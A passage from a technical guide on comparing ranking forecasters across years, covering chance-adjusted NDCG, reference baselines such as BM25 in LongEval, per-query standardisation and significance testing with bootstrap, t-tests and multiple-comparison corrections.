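Suppose a forecaster's NDCG@10 rises from 0.20 to 0.25 between two years. Five of the 500 candidates were relevant in the first year and 50 in the second, so the chance level rose from 0.015 to 0.100. The adjusted scores are (0.20 − 0.015)/0.985 = 0.188 and (0.25 − 0.100)/0.900 = 0.167, so the forecaster's performance relative to chance declined.

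The gene-ranking benchmark *AssayBench* uses this adjustment for its main score, with lists of 100 genes. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model, had an adjusted NDCG of 0.121 on laboratory screens published after 2021 and 0.083 on 19 screens from after September 2025. Its precision, which is not adjusted for chance, rose from 0.176 to 0.250. Judged by precision alone, the newer screens look easier for the model. Chance may not explain the whole disagreement, because NDCG, unlike precision, also takes account of each hit's rank and strength.

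Researchers had the same problem with datasets of different sizes in *link prediction*, which fills in missing facts in a database, such as which disease a drug treats, by ranking the possible answers. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) proposed an adjustment for chance. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) extended it to mean reciprocal rank and to the share of correct answers that rank in the top K.

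One study tested four models on four datasets, the smallest with 14 possible answers and the largest with about 40,000. If the right answer is equally likely to appear at any rank, the expected reciprocal rank is 0.232 with 14 candidates and 0.0003 with 40,000. Adjusting for this chance level lowers a mean reciprocal rank of 0.50 to 0.35 on the small dataset and leaves it at 0.50 on the large one. One model, TuckER, scored higher on Nations, the smallest dataset, than on the much larger WN18-RR before adjustment, but lower after it.

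Hoyt and colleagues adjust the average score, whereas *AssayBench* adjusts each screen's score and then averages. The choice can change which forecaster wins within a single period. Here the chance level is 0.02 for firm 1 and 0.50 for firm 2:

| | NDCG for firm 1 | NDCG for firm 2 | Mean NDCG | Adjusted after averaging | Adjusted before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.530 | 0.365 | 0.373 |
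| Forecaster B | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.358 | 0.393 |

Adjusting the average never changes which forecaster ranks higher, because it subtracts the same number from both forecasters' means and divides both results by the same number. Adjusting firm by firm gives more weight to firm 2, where each 0.01 of NDCG becomes 0.02. Anyone who knows the average chance level can also adjust a published average this way. Hoyt and colleagues provide a database of chance levels for common link-prediction datasets for this purpose.

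How bad a negative score is depends on the chance level, because the lowest possible score is −chance/(1 − chance). This minimum is −0.015 when the chance level is 0.015 and −1 when it is 0.50, so a score of −0.01 is close to the worst possible in the first case and close to random in the second.

The main text of *AssayBench* allows negative values, but the formula in its appendix replaces them with 0, which can undo the adjustment. Suppose a firm enters one class out of 500. A random top ten misses it 98% of the time and then gets an adjusted score of −0.009, while the occasional hit brings the average to exactly 0. If the evaluator replaces the negative scores with 0, the average for random lists rises to 0.009, almost the same as the chance level before adjustment. It is better to keep the negative scores, at least until after averaging.

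Hoyt and colleagues also propose a *z-score*, which divides the difference between the score and the chance level by the standard deviation of a random forecaster's score. It shows how hard a result would be to get by luck, but it also depends on the number of firms in the test. If each firm has one relevant class among 500, a random top ten contains that class for 2% of firms. A forecaster whose top ten contains it for 10% of firms has a z-score of about 6 with 100 firms and 57 with 10,000. The z-score may therefore rise from one period to the next only because the test includes more firms.

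### What remains after the adjustment

The adjustment fixes the score of a random list at 0, but a skilled forecaster's score can still depend on how many items are relevant. The model in the previous section that scored a relevant candidate above an irrelevant one 80% of the time had an expected NDCG@10 of 0.15 with five relevant items and 0.63 with fifty. After adjustment, these scores become 0.14 and 0.59, so most of the gap remains.

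The adjustment also doesn't correct for changes in the kinds of entity, the distance to the outcome window, missing records or leakage. In *AssayBench*, the score of the language model Gemini 3 Pro was related to a screen's publication year, but the screen's citation count explained most of this relationship. Well-known screens are more likely to have appeared in the model's training text.

A simple forecasting method faces more of the same difficulties than a random ranking does. These are the adjusted scores of Gemini 3 Pro and of the method that ranks genes by how often they were hits in earlier screens of the same kind:

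| Screens published | Gemini 3 Pro | Gene frequency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2021 | 0.172 | 0.169 | 0.003 |
| After 2021 | 0.157 | 0.133 | 0.024 |
| After September 2025 | 0.111 | 0.089 | 0.022 |

Gemini's score fell by about a third and the simple method's fell by nearly half, so the later screens were probably harder to predict. Gemini's lead over the simple method grew. The last row is uncertain because the newest group has only 19 screens, from five papers.

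### Comparing with a reference forecaster

A *reference forecaster* is a simple, fixed method scored in every period on the same entities, candidates and outcomes as the forecaster under test, so a change in difficulty should affect both. *Replicability Measures for Longitudinal Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Keller, Breuer and Schaer, 2024) compares two measures that use a reference, both adapted from research on whether experiments can be repeated, with a simpler measure that does not.

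Let F₁ and F₂ be the forecaster's mean scores in the first and second periods, and P₁ and P₂ the reference forecaster's.

relative change = (F₁ − F₂) / F₁

delta relative improvement = (F₁ − P₁)/P₁ − (F₂ − P₂)/P₂

effect ratio = (F₂ − P₂) / (F₁ − P₁)

*Relative change* is the share of its first-period score that the forecaster lost, so a positive value means the score fell. *Delta relative improvement* is calculated by expressing the forecaster's lead as a share of the reference score in each period, then subtracting the second share from the first. For a forecaster that leads in both periods, a positive value means the lead shrank relative to the reference score. The *effect ratio* is the share of the first-period lead that remains in the second period, so a value of 1 means the forecaster kept all of its lead.

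The last two measures make different assumptions about how a hard year affects scores. In this invented example, the hard year either halves both scores or takes 0.10 off each:

| | First year | Scores halved | 0.10 taken off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Relative change | | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Delta relative improvement | | 0 | −0.50 |
| Effect ratio | | 0.50 | 1 |

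If a hard year halves everyone's score, delta relative improvement correctly shows no change in the forecaster's advantage, while the effect ratio wrongly shows it falling by half. The effect ratio is the right measure if the hard year instead subtracts the same amount from everyone's score. Evaluators rarely know which case is closer to the truth, so a conclusion is safer when both measures support it.

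The names vary between publications. Keller and colleagues call relative change the "result delta" and use "RI" (relative improvement) for the lead divided by the reference score. In the 2025 edition of LongEval, a series of tests for search systems, "RI" means relative change instead, so a positive "improvement" means that the system got worse. In an earlier plan for that edition, Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues (2025) called the same quantity "Relative nDCG Drop".

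### Search systems tested on later months

LongEval tests how well search systems keep performing as web pages, queries and relevant results change. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 19 teams submitted 45 sets of results for web search and 23 for scientific papers. The teams trained their systems once and couldn't retrain them for the later tests.

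The web data came from Qwant, a French search engine. The training set had 19 million documents and 119,341 queries from June 2022 to February 2023. The test set had 14 million documents and 63,416 queries, in six monthly snapshots from March to August 2023. The organisers determined which documents were relevant using a statistical model of users' clicks. Months that were further apart had fewer documents in common.

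The reference was BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by how well their words match the query. Another baseline, qrel-boost, moved documents up if they had been relevant to the same query in the past ("qrel" means a relevance judgment). It is similar to a persistence forecast. This table shows NDCG@10 for five systems. The last three columns compare March with August and are calculated from the rounded scores.

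| System | March | May | August | Relative change | Delta relative improvement | Effect ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 | 0.10 | | |
| qrel-boost | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.374 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| RACOON, run 1 | 0.546 | 0.452 | 0.368 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Multilingual dense | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.073 | −1.15 | −0.17 | 0.73 |

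In March, qrel-boost led BM25 by 0.529 − 0.282 = 0.247. By August the lead had fallen to 0.374 − 0.254 = 0.120, a little under half the March lead. The published effect ratio is 0.484, which differs slightly from the one in the table because the organisers left out up to 73 queries for which BM25 returned nothing.

BM25 lost 10% of its score and qrel-boost lost 29%, so a general rise in difficulty is unlikely to explain all of qrel-boost's decline. Another likely cause is the age of the relevance judgments, which ended in February and so were about a month old for the March test and six months old for the August one. RACOON's system also used past judgments, and it lost even more. RISE concentrated on creating titles for documents and matching queries to web addresses. Its score fell less, by 22%, and it moved from third place in March to first in August.

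How quickly a system appears to age also depends on the starting point. From March to May, almost half of the systems improved, and qrel-boost kept 83% of its lead. From May to August, qrel-boost kept only 59%.

The order of the web systems changed much less than their scores. Kendall's τ between the orders was 0.930 for March and May and 0.893 for March and August, so about one pair of systems in twenty changed order over the longer interval. The choice of cutoff made little difference to the top of the order. In August, the first three systems were the same under NDCG@10 and NDCG@1000, while the fourth and fifth swapped places.

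The science task used searches on CORE, a large collection of open-access papers. The first snapshot ran from mid-November to mid-December 2024, and the second covered January 2025. NDCG@10 more than doubled for 12 of the 20 systems that scored above 0 in both snapshots. One version of BM25 that searched the full text of papers rose from 0.102 to 0.292.

Nobody had retrained the systems, so they are unlikely to have improved this much in a month or two. The test had changed, from 99 queries in the first snapshot to 492 different ones in the second. The LongEval results don't show how much of the rise came from the queries, the documents or the clicks.

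The order of the systems was less stable too. Kendall's τ was 0.500, so about a quarter of the pairs of systems changed order. Cancellieri and colleagues found that the order seemed to vary more between snapshots than between cutoffs, but some systems still differed greatly between cutoffs. In the first snapshot, a version of qrel-boost had an NDCG@10 of 0.061, compared with 0.102 for full-text BM25, but an NDCG@1000 of 0.274, compared with 0.156 for BM25. It was probably finding many relevant papers but ranking most of them below the top ten.

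**The 2026 edition.** Wu and Yang (2026), in *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci*, report official results for seven systems, their own five and two baselines, over three periods of 2025. Their best system searched the full text of papers and took publication dates into account. These are the NDCG@10 scores:

| System | March to May | June to August | September to November |
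|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 on titles and abstracts | 0.270 | 0.236 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3, a neural baseline | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.125 |
| Full-text BM25 | 0.275 | 0.239 | 0.153 |
| Full-text BM25 with dates | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.180 |

The best system's score fell by 37%, but its lead over the official BM25 baseline grew from 0.015 to 0.040. The effect ratio is 2.7 and the delta relative improvement is −0.23, so its advantage appears to have grown by both measures. The team had developed its systems on data from the first period. If the systems had been fitted too closely to that data, the lead would probably have shrunk. But the first lead was very small, and Wu and Yang give no significance tests.

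Their paper also shows why these measures should be reported with their formulas. The official results use the 2024 definition of delta relative improvement. In a separate analysis, Wu and Yang subtract the reference's relative change from the system's and define the effect ratio as one relative change divided by the other. Those definitions would change the same system's delta relative improvement from −0.23 to −0.11 and its effect ratio from 2.7 to 0.77.

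### Standardising each entity's scores

*Standardisation* compares a forecaster's score for an entity with the scores of a whole group of forecasters for that entity, rather than with a single reference. A common version subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. LongEval used *empirical standardisation*, which replaces a score with the share of systems that scored no higher on the same query. If five forecasters score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60 for a firm, the fourth gets 4/5, or 0.80. If all five scores halve the next year, the fourth forecaster still gets 0.80.

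Standardising the scores removes any change in difficulty that leaves the forecasters in the same order, even if the change differs from firm to firm. It also keeps a few easy firms with widely spread scores from dominating the average. In the science task, standardising raised Kendall's τ between the two snapshots from 0.500 to 0.587.

Standardising scores also changes how individual systems compare over time. The NDCG@10 of OpenWebSearch's version of BM25 rose from 0.161 to 0.216 between the science snapshots, but its standardised score fell from 0.864 to 0.804 because other systems improved more. On the web data, qrel-boost had the highest standardised score in August, and Cancellieri and colleagues describe it as stable, although it had lost more than half of its lead over BM25. These findings are compatible because many competing systems had also declined, including others that relied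 on past judgments.

Standardised scores depend on who else took part. If several weak forecasters drop out after the first year, everyone who remains moves down the scale, even if their forecasts are just as good as before. The evaluator needs the same group in both periods and can't calculate one forecaster's scores without the others' results.

Ties can inflate the standardised scores of poor systems. In the first science snapshot, three systems had an NDCG@10 of 0.000 but a standardised score of 0.698, compared with 0.864 for the best system. Most systems probably found nothing relevant in the top ten for many of the queries. On those queries, a system that scores 0 ties with most of the others, and the formula counts every tied system as one that scored no higher. Giving tied systems the average of their positions would reduce this problem.

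### When the ratios mislead

The effect ratio divides by the first lead, so a lead close to zero can produce a huge ratio. In the 2024 study by Keller and colleagues, the neural search system E5 had a precision@10 of 0.096 at first, against 0.095 for BM25. Later the scores were 0.123 and 0.110. The lead grew by only about 0.012, but the effect ratio was 17.4.

A system can have a large positive effect ratio even when its performance has declined. One LongEval web system that expanded queries using past judgments initially scored 0.283 against BM25's 0.282, but later scored 0.216 against 0.254. Its published effect ratio is 24.2, whereas the rounded scores for all queries give about −38. The published ratio leaves out queries on which BM25 found nothing, which apparently turned the system's tiny initial lead into a tiny deficit and made the ratio positive.

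When a forecaster starts behind the reference, the effect ratio measures how much of its deficit remains. In the 2026 results, Qwen3's deficit to BM25 shrank from 0.042 to 0.015, but its effect ratio of 0.36 makes this improvement look like a loss. A negative ratio shows only that the forecaster and the reference swapped places. In the 2025 science task, the full-text BM25 went from 0.033 behind the reference to 0.120 ahead, a ratio of −3.6. A system that went from 0.033 ahead to 0.120 behind would have the same ratio.

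How much a system's lead changes between periods depends on the baseline. The lead of Wu and Yang's best system over the official BM25 baseline grew 2.7-fold, while its lead over Qwen3 hardly changed, going from 0.057 to 0.055 (an effect ratio of 0.96). Both figures are correct, and they differ because the two baselines declined at different rates.

A reference helps only if whatever makes a year hard affects it and the forecaster in the same way. Suppose firms return to fewer of their old patent classes, so a persistence forecast falls from 0.79 to 0.51, as in the battery maker's case. A forecaster that scored 0.85 in both years would see its lead over the persistence forecast grow from 0.06 to 0.34, an effect ratio of 5.7. It may deserve credit for coping with the change, but the ratio mostly reflects the weakness of the persistence forecast. An evaluator should therefore use at least two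 references that work differently, such as a persistence forecast and a list of the classes that similar firms enter most often. If the references lead to different conclusions, the evaluator should report the results for each.

The reference must also stay fixed. If its developers retrain it or change its settings between periods, a smaller lead over it may mean that the reference got better. A persistence forecast can use newer data each year, as long as the rule for turning the data into a list stays the same.

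A system can be persistent and still perform badly. The multilingual system in the LongEval table had the lowest score in March, 0.034, and scored 0.033 in May. Its published relative change was 0.019 and its effect ratio was 1.04, so by both measures it was one of the most persistent systems in the test. In the science task, the system with the effect ratio closest to 1 was 0.112 behind BM25 in the first snapshot and 0.111 behind in the second.

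Choosing a system because its score declined little can be a mistake. RACOON's first run lost a third of its NDCG between March and August but still scored far higher in August than BM25, which lost a tenth. Cancellieri and colleagues report that in LongEval's 2024 edition, ranking the systems by NDCG gave similar orders in the two test periods, but ranking them by relative drop did not. A small drop over one interval may therefore be a poor guide to the drop over the next.

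All these problems are easier to spot when the evaluator publishes the four scores behind each ratio. For example, readers are much less likely to misread "the lead went from 0.001 to 0.013" than "the effect ratio was 17.4".

### Keeping the same entities

If the mix of entities changes, it may be better to score only those present in every period. Keller and colleagues did this with an earlier set of Qwant data from June, July and September 2022. They kept only the 124 queries that appeared in all three months, which ruled out changes in the queries as an explanation for changes in the scores, but not changes in the documents or in users' clicks.

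They then compared five systems with BM25. One of them, monoT5, uses a neural network to reorder BM25's results. Its full-list NDCG rose from 0.295 in June to 0.311 in September, but BM25's rose from 0.269 to 0.306, so monoT5's lead in September was only 19% of its lead in June. Two months can differ in difficulty even when the queries are the same, so the evaluator may still need a reference forecaster.

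A common set also allows comparisons for each entity. Another system, which combined several rankings, had almost the same mean NDCG in June (0.285) and July (0.282), but its changes on individual queries ranged from −0.4 to 0.8. Gains and losses that large would matter to anyone who depended on a particular query.

The main drawback of the common set is that it is a smaller and less typical sample. With only 124 queries, few differences between the systems and BM25 were statistically significant. The systems' scores were also closer together and rose less over time than on the full set. Queries that people make every month may differ from those that appear once, so results on the common set may not describe all searches.

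For patent forecasts, the firms present in every year would tend to be older and larger. A common set is the better choice for an investor who follows the same fifty firms, or for a developer who wants to know whether a method has got worse at the same task. It suits a service that makes lists for whichever firms are active poorly, because it leaves out new firms. As with any filter, the evaluator should define the set by what is known on each forecast date, such as a minimum number of earlier patents, not by the outcomes.

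Another option is to keep the mix of firms constant, rather than the firms themselves. In the previous section's example, the overall mean fell from 0.40 to 0.33, although the forecaster had improved for both small and large firms. Giving the two groups equal weight in both years produces means of 0.40 and 0.45, which show the improvement. This method keeps all the firms, but it corrects only for the characteristics used to form the groups. Each group also needs enough firms in every period to give a reliable mean.

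## Judging whether a change over time is real

Adjusting for difficulty makes scores from different years easier to compare, but a gap between them may still be luck. Averaging all the years can hide a change. If over five years forecaster A's mean NDCG@10 falls from 0.30 to 0.18 and B's rises from 0.18 to 0.30, both in equal steps, each averages 0.24. Someone choosing a forecaster for the sixth year would probably still want B.

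### Scores plotted year by year

In *Time-dependent Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, Scheidt and Beel (2021) tested six recommendation algorithms on ten datasets of films, products and local businesses. They made 4 to 18 versions of each dataset, each containing all the data up to a different monthly or yearly cutoff. For every version, they retrained the algorithms and tested them on the last 20% of each user's ratings.

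They report that scores changed over time on 90% of the datasets and that the order of the algorithms changed on 60%. The 60% figure seems to count only datasets where the order changed often. By NDCG, the order changed at least once on nine of the ten datasets and at least three times on six. The best algorithm changed on only two datasets.

On Amazon toy ratings, a simple list of popular items scored highest in the first year, and a method based on similar items scored highest in the second. The ranking of methods kept changing until the tenth year and then stayed the same for the last five. Some of that later stability comes from the experiment's design, because a user who stopped rating toys in 2008 contributes the same test ratings to every later version of the dataset, so successive scores share much of their data.

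Two student teams at the University of Siegen, where Beel works, repeated the study in 2025. Kühn and Wunderlich, in *A Replication & Reproduction of "Time-dependent Evaluation of Recommender Systems"*, reran the study on three of the original datasets and added five datasets and three algorithms. The order of the algorithms changed on all five new datasets, and the best algorithm changed on two. Scheidt and Beel had found that larger datasets were more stable. Among the new datasets, however, the order was fairly stable on the smallest, with 16,200 ratings, but not on the largest, with about 370,000.

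Nlend, Paesler and Reising, in *Temporal Evaluation of Recommender Algorithms*, found that the best algorithm changed on six of ten datasets. They also found that the original code didn't fix its random seeds, so two runs on the same data gave different results. Some of the recorded changes in order may therefore be due to chance in training. On Amazon's instant videos, a dataset both teams used, Kühn and Wunderlich counted 18 changes of order, two of them at the top, while Nlend and colleagues describe the ranking as stable throughout.

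Andronov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *CVTT* ("cross-validation through time"), avoided the shared test data by using rolling evaluation, tuning each method on one month and testing it on the next. They plotted NDCG@10 for four methods on three datasets. Most lines were fairly flat, but some sudden shifts affected only certain methods. Training on a longer history often lowered the score, so a falling line can also mean that a method is relying on old data. A weakness is that the study kept only users who were active in every period, which left 6,135 of 889,000 Amazon users, and nobody could have identified them in advance.

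The order of the methods was steadier in *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (Vaez Barenji, Parajuli and Ekstrand, 2025), which tested four methods on book data from Goodreads. The researchers trained each method on two years of data and tested it on the next two months, repeating this from 2009 to 2017. The methods changed places only a few times, but the gap between the best and worst appeared to widen.

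All these studies found that scores change over time. They disagree on how often the order of the algorithms changes, partly because some include early versions of a dataset with very few ratings. None tests whether a particular reversal is larger than chance would produce, so their counts include swaps between algorithms that were almost equally good. The right test for this depends on the exact question: whether A is better than B this year, whether A is better than B across years, or whether A has improved.

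### Is A better than B this year?

A and B have ranked the same classes for the same firms, so the evaluator can subtract B's NDCG from A's for each firm. A *paired bootstrap* then shows how much the average difference depends on which firms were in the test:

1. Draw firms at random until there are as many as in the original test, allowing the same firm to come up more than once.
2. Average the differences for the firms drawn.
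3. Repeat this 10,000 times and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

If this 95% interval excludes 0, the choice of firms is unlikely to explain the lead. *Action-On-Item Preference Flow* (2026), a study of personalised recommendation, uses a one-sided version of this test for NDCG@5 and NDCG@10. It notes that the result applies to fixed, trained systems and doesn't cover variation from retraining them or splitting the data differently.

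Pairing makes the test much more sensitive, because a firm that is hard for A is usually hard for B too. Suppose 1,000 firms have scores with a standard deviation of 0.30, the correlation between A's and B's scores is 0.8, and A leads by 0.02. The interval for A's lead is −0.006 to 0.046 if the two sets of scores are treated as unrelated, and 0.008 to 0.032 if they are paired.

If training involves randomness, the evaluator should average each firm's scores over several training runs before testing. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2026) averages over three runs per model. Treating those runs as separate observations would count each user three times and make the sample look larger than it is.

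A paired t-test usually gives almost the same answer as the bootstrap when there are many firms. A common alternative is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and compares the ranks of A's wins with those of B's. *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* (Urbano, 2026) points out that the test assumes the differences are symmetric, which is false if, for example, A is slightly better for most firms and much worse for a few.

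Urbano simulated skewed differences with a true mean of zero, so a test at the 5% level should give a false positive in 5% of trials.

| Number of differences | False alarms, t-test | False alarms, Wilcoxon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.4% | 0% |
| 50 | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| 500 | 5.2% | 62.9% |
| 5,000 | 5.0% | 100% |

The Wilcoxon test gets worse with more data because it detects the skew more reliably. Urbano also examined 53,703 pairs of real search systems and found that skewed differences were typical.

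Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, reach the opposite conclusion. In their experiments with TREC data, the Wilcoxon test with a correction for multiple comparisons had the right error rate at typical sample sizes and detected real differences best. Such search tests often have only about 50 topics. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2023), in *Inference at Scale*, simulated tests with up to 20,000 users or queries and advised against the Wilcoxon test at that scale. The t-test or the bootstrap is therefore the safer choice for comparing mean NDCG over thousands of firms.

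Ihemelandu and Ekstrand also found that, with samples this large, every test they tried detected even tiny differences. The evaluator should therefore report the size of the lead, since even a tiny lead can be statistically significant when the test has many users.

### Is A better than B across years?

For this question, each year provides one observation, which is A's mean NDCG minus B's. With five years, the 95% interval is:

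mean difference ± 2.776 × s/√5

Here s is the standard deviation of the five differences, and 2.776 is the t-test's multiplier for five observations. The table shows four invented cases.

| A's lead over B | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.024 | 0.010 to 0.038 |
| Shrinking | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.024 | −0.002 to 0.050 |
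| One very bad year | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.008 | −0.041 to 0.057 |
| One very good year | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.044 | −0.011 to 0.099 |

One unusual year can widen the interval enough to include 0, even if that year favours A. In the last row, A's average lead is nearly twice as large as in the steady case, but the yearly leads vary so much more that the interval includes 0. The evaluator should report the result with and without the unusual year, and should drop that year altogether only for a reason unrelated to who won, such as incomplete patent records.

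The shrinking lead has the same mean as the steady one, but A has no lead left by year 5. The interval doesn't depend on the order of the five years, so the evaluator also needs to look at them in sequence. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) study how to test whether two forecasters are equally accurate on average when the gap between them changes over time, in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*.

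Counting wins doesn't help much with only five years. If A and B were equally likely to win each year, there would be a 6.25% chance that one of them won all five, so even that result isn't significant at the 5% level. The Wilcoxon test has the same limit, which is why it never produced a false positive with five differences in Urbano's simulation.

Finance researchers have long used one observation per year, an approach known as the Fama–MacBeth method. *t-Statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference* (Ibragimov and Müller, 2010) gives a formal justification. If the yearly differences are independent and roughly normal, a t-test at the 5% level gives false alarms no more than 5% of the time, even if some years are much noisier than others, for example because they include fewer firms. Strong skew can cause extra false alarms, as it did in Urbano's simulation. The multiplier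 is also larger when there are fewer years, and would be 4.303 for the three test years of the trade task in the Temporal Graph Benchmark.

### Why more firms don't replace more years

Events that affect a whole industry can help or hurt a forecaster on hundreds of firms at once. If a new subsidy leads many firms to file battery patents, and forecaster A happens to rank battery classes highly, A will do well that year whether the test has 1,000 firms or 100,000.

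The standard error of A's average lead therefore has two parts:

standard error = √(σ_year²/T + σ_firm²/(T × n))

T is the number of years and n is the number of firms per year. σ_year is the standard deviation of A's underlying lead across years, and σ_firm is the standard deviation of its lead across firms within a year. The table sets σ_firm to 0.22, the median Urbano found for pairs of search systems, and σ_year to 0.02, an invented value.

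| Years | Firms per year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.021 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.011 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.009 |

Testing 200 firms in each of five years is much more informative than testing a million firms in one year. A bootstrap over 10,000 firms in a single year would give a standard error of 0.002, because it leaves out variation between years. If A led B by 0.02 that year, the confidence interval would be 0.016 to 0.024. This would be good evidence that A was better that year, but B could easily be ahead the next.

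### Has A itself improved?

Comparing A's scores from two years is harder because the outcomes are different, and usually many of the firms are too. Pairing the two scores of each firm that appears in both years accounts for the change in firms but not the change in outcomes.

Comparing several early years with several later ones is better. Ibragimov and Müller's later paper, *Inference with few heterogeneous clusters*, extends their method to two groups like these. Suppose A's chance-adjusted NDCG was 0.18, 0.21 and 0.19 in the first three years and 0.22, 0.20 and 0.24 in the next three. The mean rose by 0.027, but with the cautious multiplier for three observations, 4.303, the interval for the change runs from −0.036 to 0.089. Because the interval includes zero, these six years are not enough to show that A's scores really rose. Even if they were, the evaluator would still need to check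 whether the reference forecaster's scores rose too.

Keeping an old version of A allows a much better test. The evaluator can generate lists from the old and new versions for the same forecast date and compare their scores firm by firm, because both are scored against the same outcomes.

Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, ran a test like this on Goodreads data. They trained three recommenders on data up to the end of 2013, trained them again with 2014 included, and tested both versions on 2014 choices held out of training. Retraining raised the hit rate for lists of 20 by 0.18 for a method based on similar users and by about 0.28 for the other two. Much of this gain came from the test's design, because the researchers had relabelled half of the 2014 books as new items, which the old versions couldn't recommend.

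In that study, only the training data changed. If A's developers have changed its method too, the evaluator should also retrain the old method on the new data. Comparing the two methods on the same data then shows whether the change helped, at least in that year.

### Overlapping windows and recurring firms

The yearly t-test assumes that the years are independent. If the evaluator makes a forecast every year but gives each one a two-year outcome window, the 2018 forecast covers 2018 and 2019, and the 2019 forecast covers 2019 and 2020. A good 2019 for A counts twice. Five such windows cover only six years, and the usual formula would give a standard error about two-thirds of the correct value, even if the calendar years themselves were independent.

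Using only every second forecast removes the overlap but leaves three observations out of five. The alternative is the *Diebold–Mariano test*, common in economics, which divides the average difference by a standard error that allows for correlation between neighbouring periods. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, multiplies the result by a correction for small samples:

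√((N + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/N) / N)

N is the number of forecasts and h is how many periods ahead each one is made. With h = 2, the correction is 0.99 for the roughly 200 forecasts in that study, but 0.69 for five. Even with the correction, five forecasts are far too few to estimate the correlation reliably.

*Block resampling* is a version of the bootstrap for periods that depend on each other. With 60 monthly differences, for example, the evaluator could draw ten blocks of six consecutive months, average the differences in them, and repeat this thousands of times. Keeping neighbouring months together preserves most of the dependence between them. The best block length is rarely obvious, so *Matrix-Aware Proper Scoring Rules and Significance Testing for Correlation and Covariance Forecasts* (2026), which describes a software package, tries several and recommends reporting the least favourable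 result. Ibragimov and Müller note that block methods rely on having many nearly independent blocks, and five yearly differences can't be divided into many blocks.

Firms that recur cause a different problem. Suppose the test uses the same 50 firms every year and A happens to suit them. A's lead will look steady, and the yearly interval will be a fair guide to how A will do on those firms in other years but too narrow for other firms. The evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole firms, keeping all of a firm's years together. Similarly, *AutoLR* (2026), which describes automated experiments on a commercial recommender, resamples its 1,586 completed evaluations by whole sessions of related experiments, because evaluations in the same session may share data.

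### Many cutoffs, metrics and years

An evaluator who compares forecasters A and B at four cutoffs, on three metrics and in five years runs 60 tests. Even if they are equally good, about three of the tests will be significant at the 5% level. Ferro and Sanderson (2024), in *Uncontextualized significance considered dangerous*, conclude that search experiments probably contain substantial numbers of false positives and that correcting for multiple tests is critical.

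The *Holm correction* limits the chance of even one false positive. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.05/m, 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, where m is the number of tests, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the results before that point count as significant. The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/m, finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

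| p-value | Holm limit | Significant? | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | yes | 0.010 | yes |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | yes | 0.020 | yes |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | no | 0.030 | yes |
| 0.035 | 0.025 | no | 0.040 | yes |
| 0.200 | 0.050 | no | 0.050 | no |

Holm suits a final claim that A is better, where even one false positive would be a serious problem. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for promising results to check on later data. Both corrections must count every test, including any that the evaluator ran but left out of the report. Neither fixes a flawed test, so p-values from thousands of firms in one year remain misleading as evidence about other years. Choosing one main metric and one main K in advance avoids much of the multiple-testing problem.

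### What to show

The clearest presentation is a graph with a line for each forecaster, like the one Ng and colleagues drew. It should include the reference forecaster and a 95% interval around each point. A separate panel should show A's lead over B with its own interval, because the intervals around two lines can overlap even when the paired difference is clearly above 0. The evaluator should give the number of firms and the average R and N for each year beneath the graph.

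These invented figures match the steady lead in the earlier example. The reference is a list of the classes that similar firms enter most often.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, NDCG@10 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| B, NDCG@10 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Reference, NDCG@10 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| A's lead over B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
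| 95% interval for the lead | 0.006 to 0.034 | 0.016 to 0.044 | −0.004 to 0.024 | 0.026 to 0.054 | 0.006 to 0.034 |
| Firms | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average relevant classes (R) | 5.1 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 5.3 |
| Average candidates (N) | 600 | 598 | 603 | 601 | 596 |

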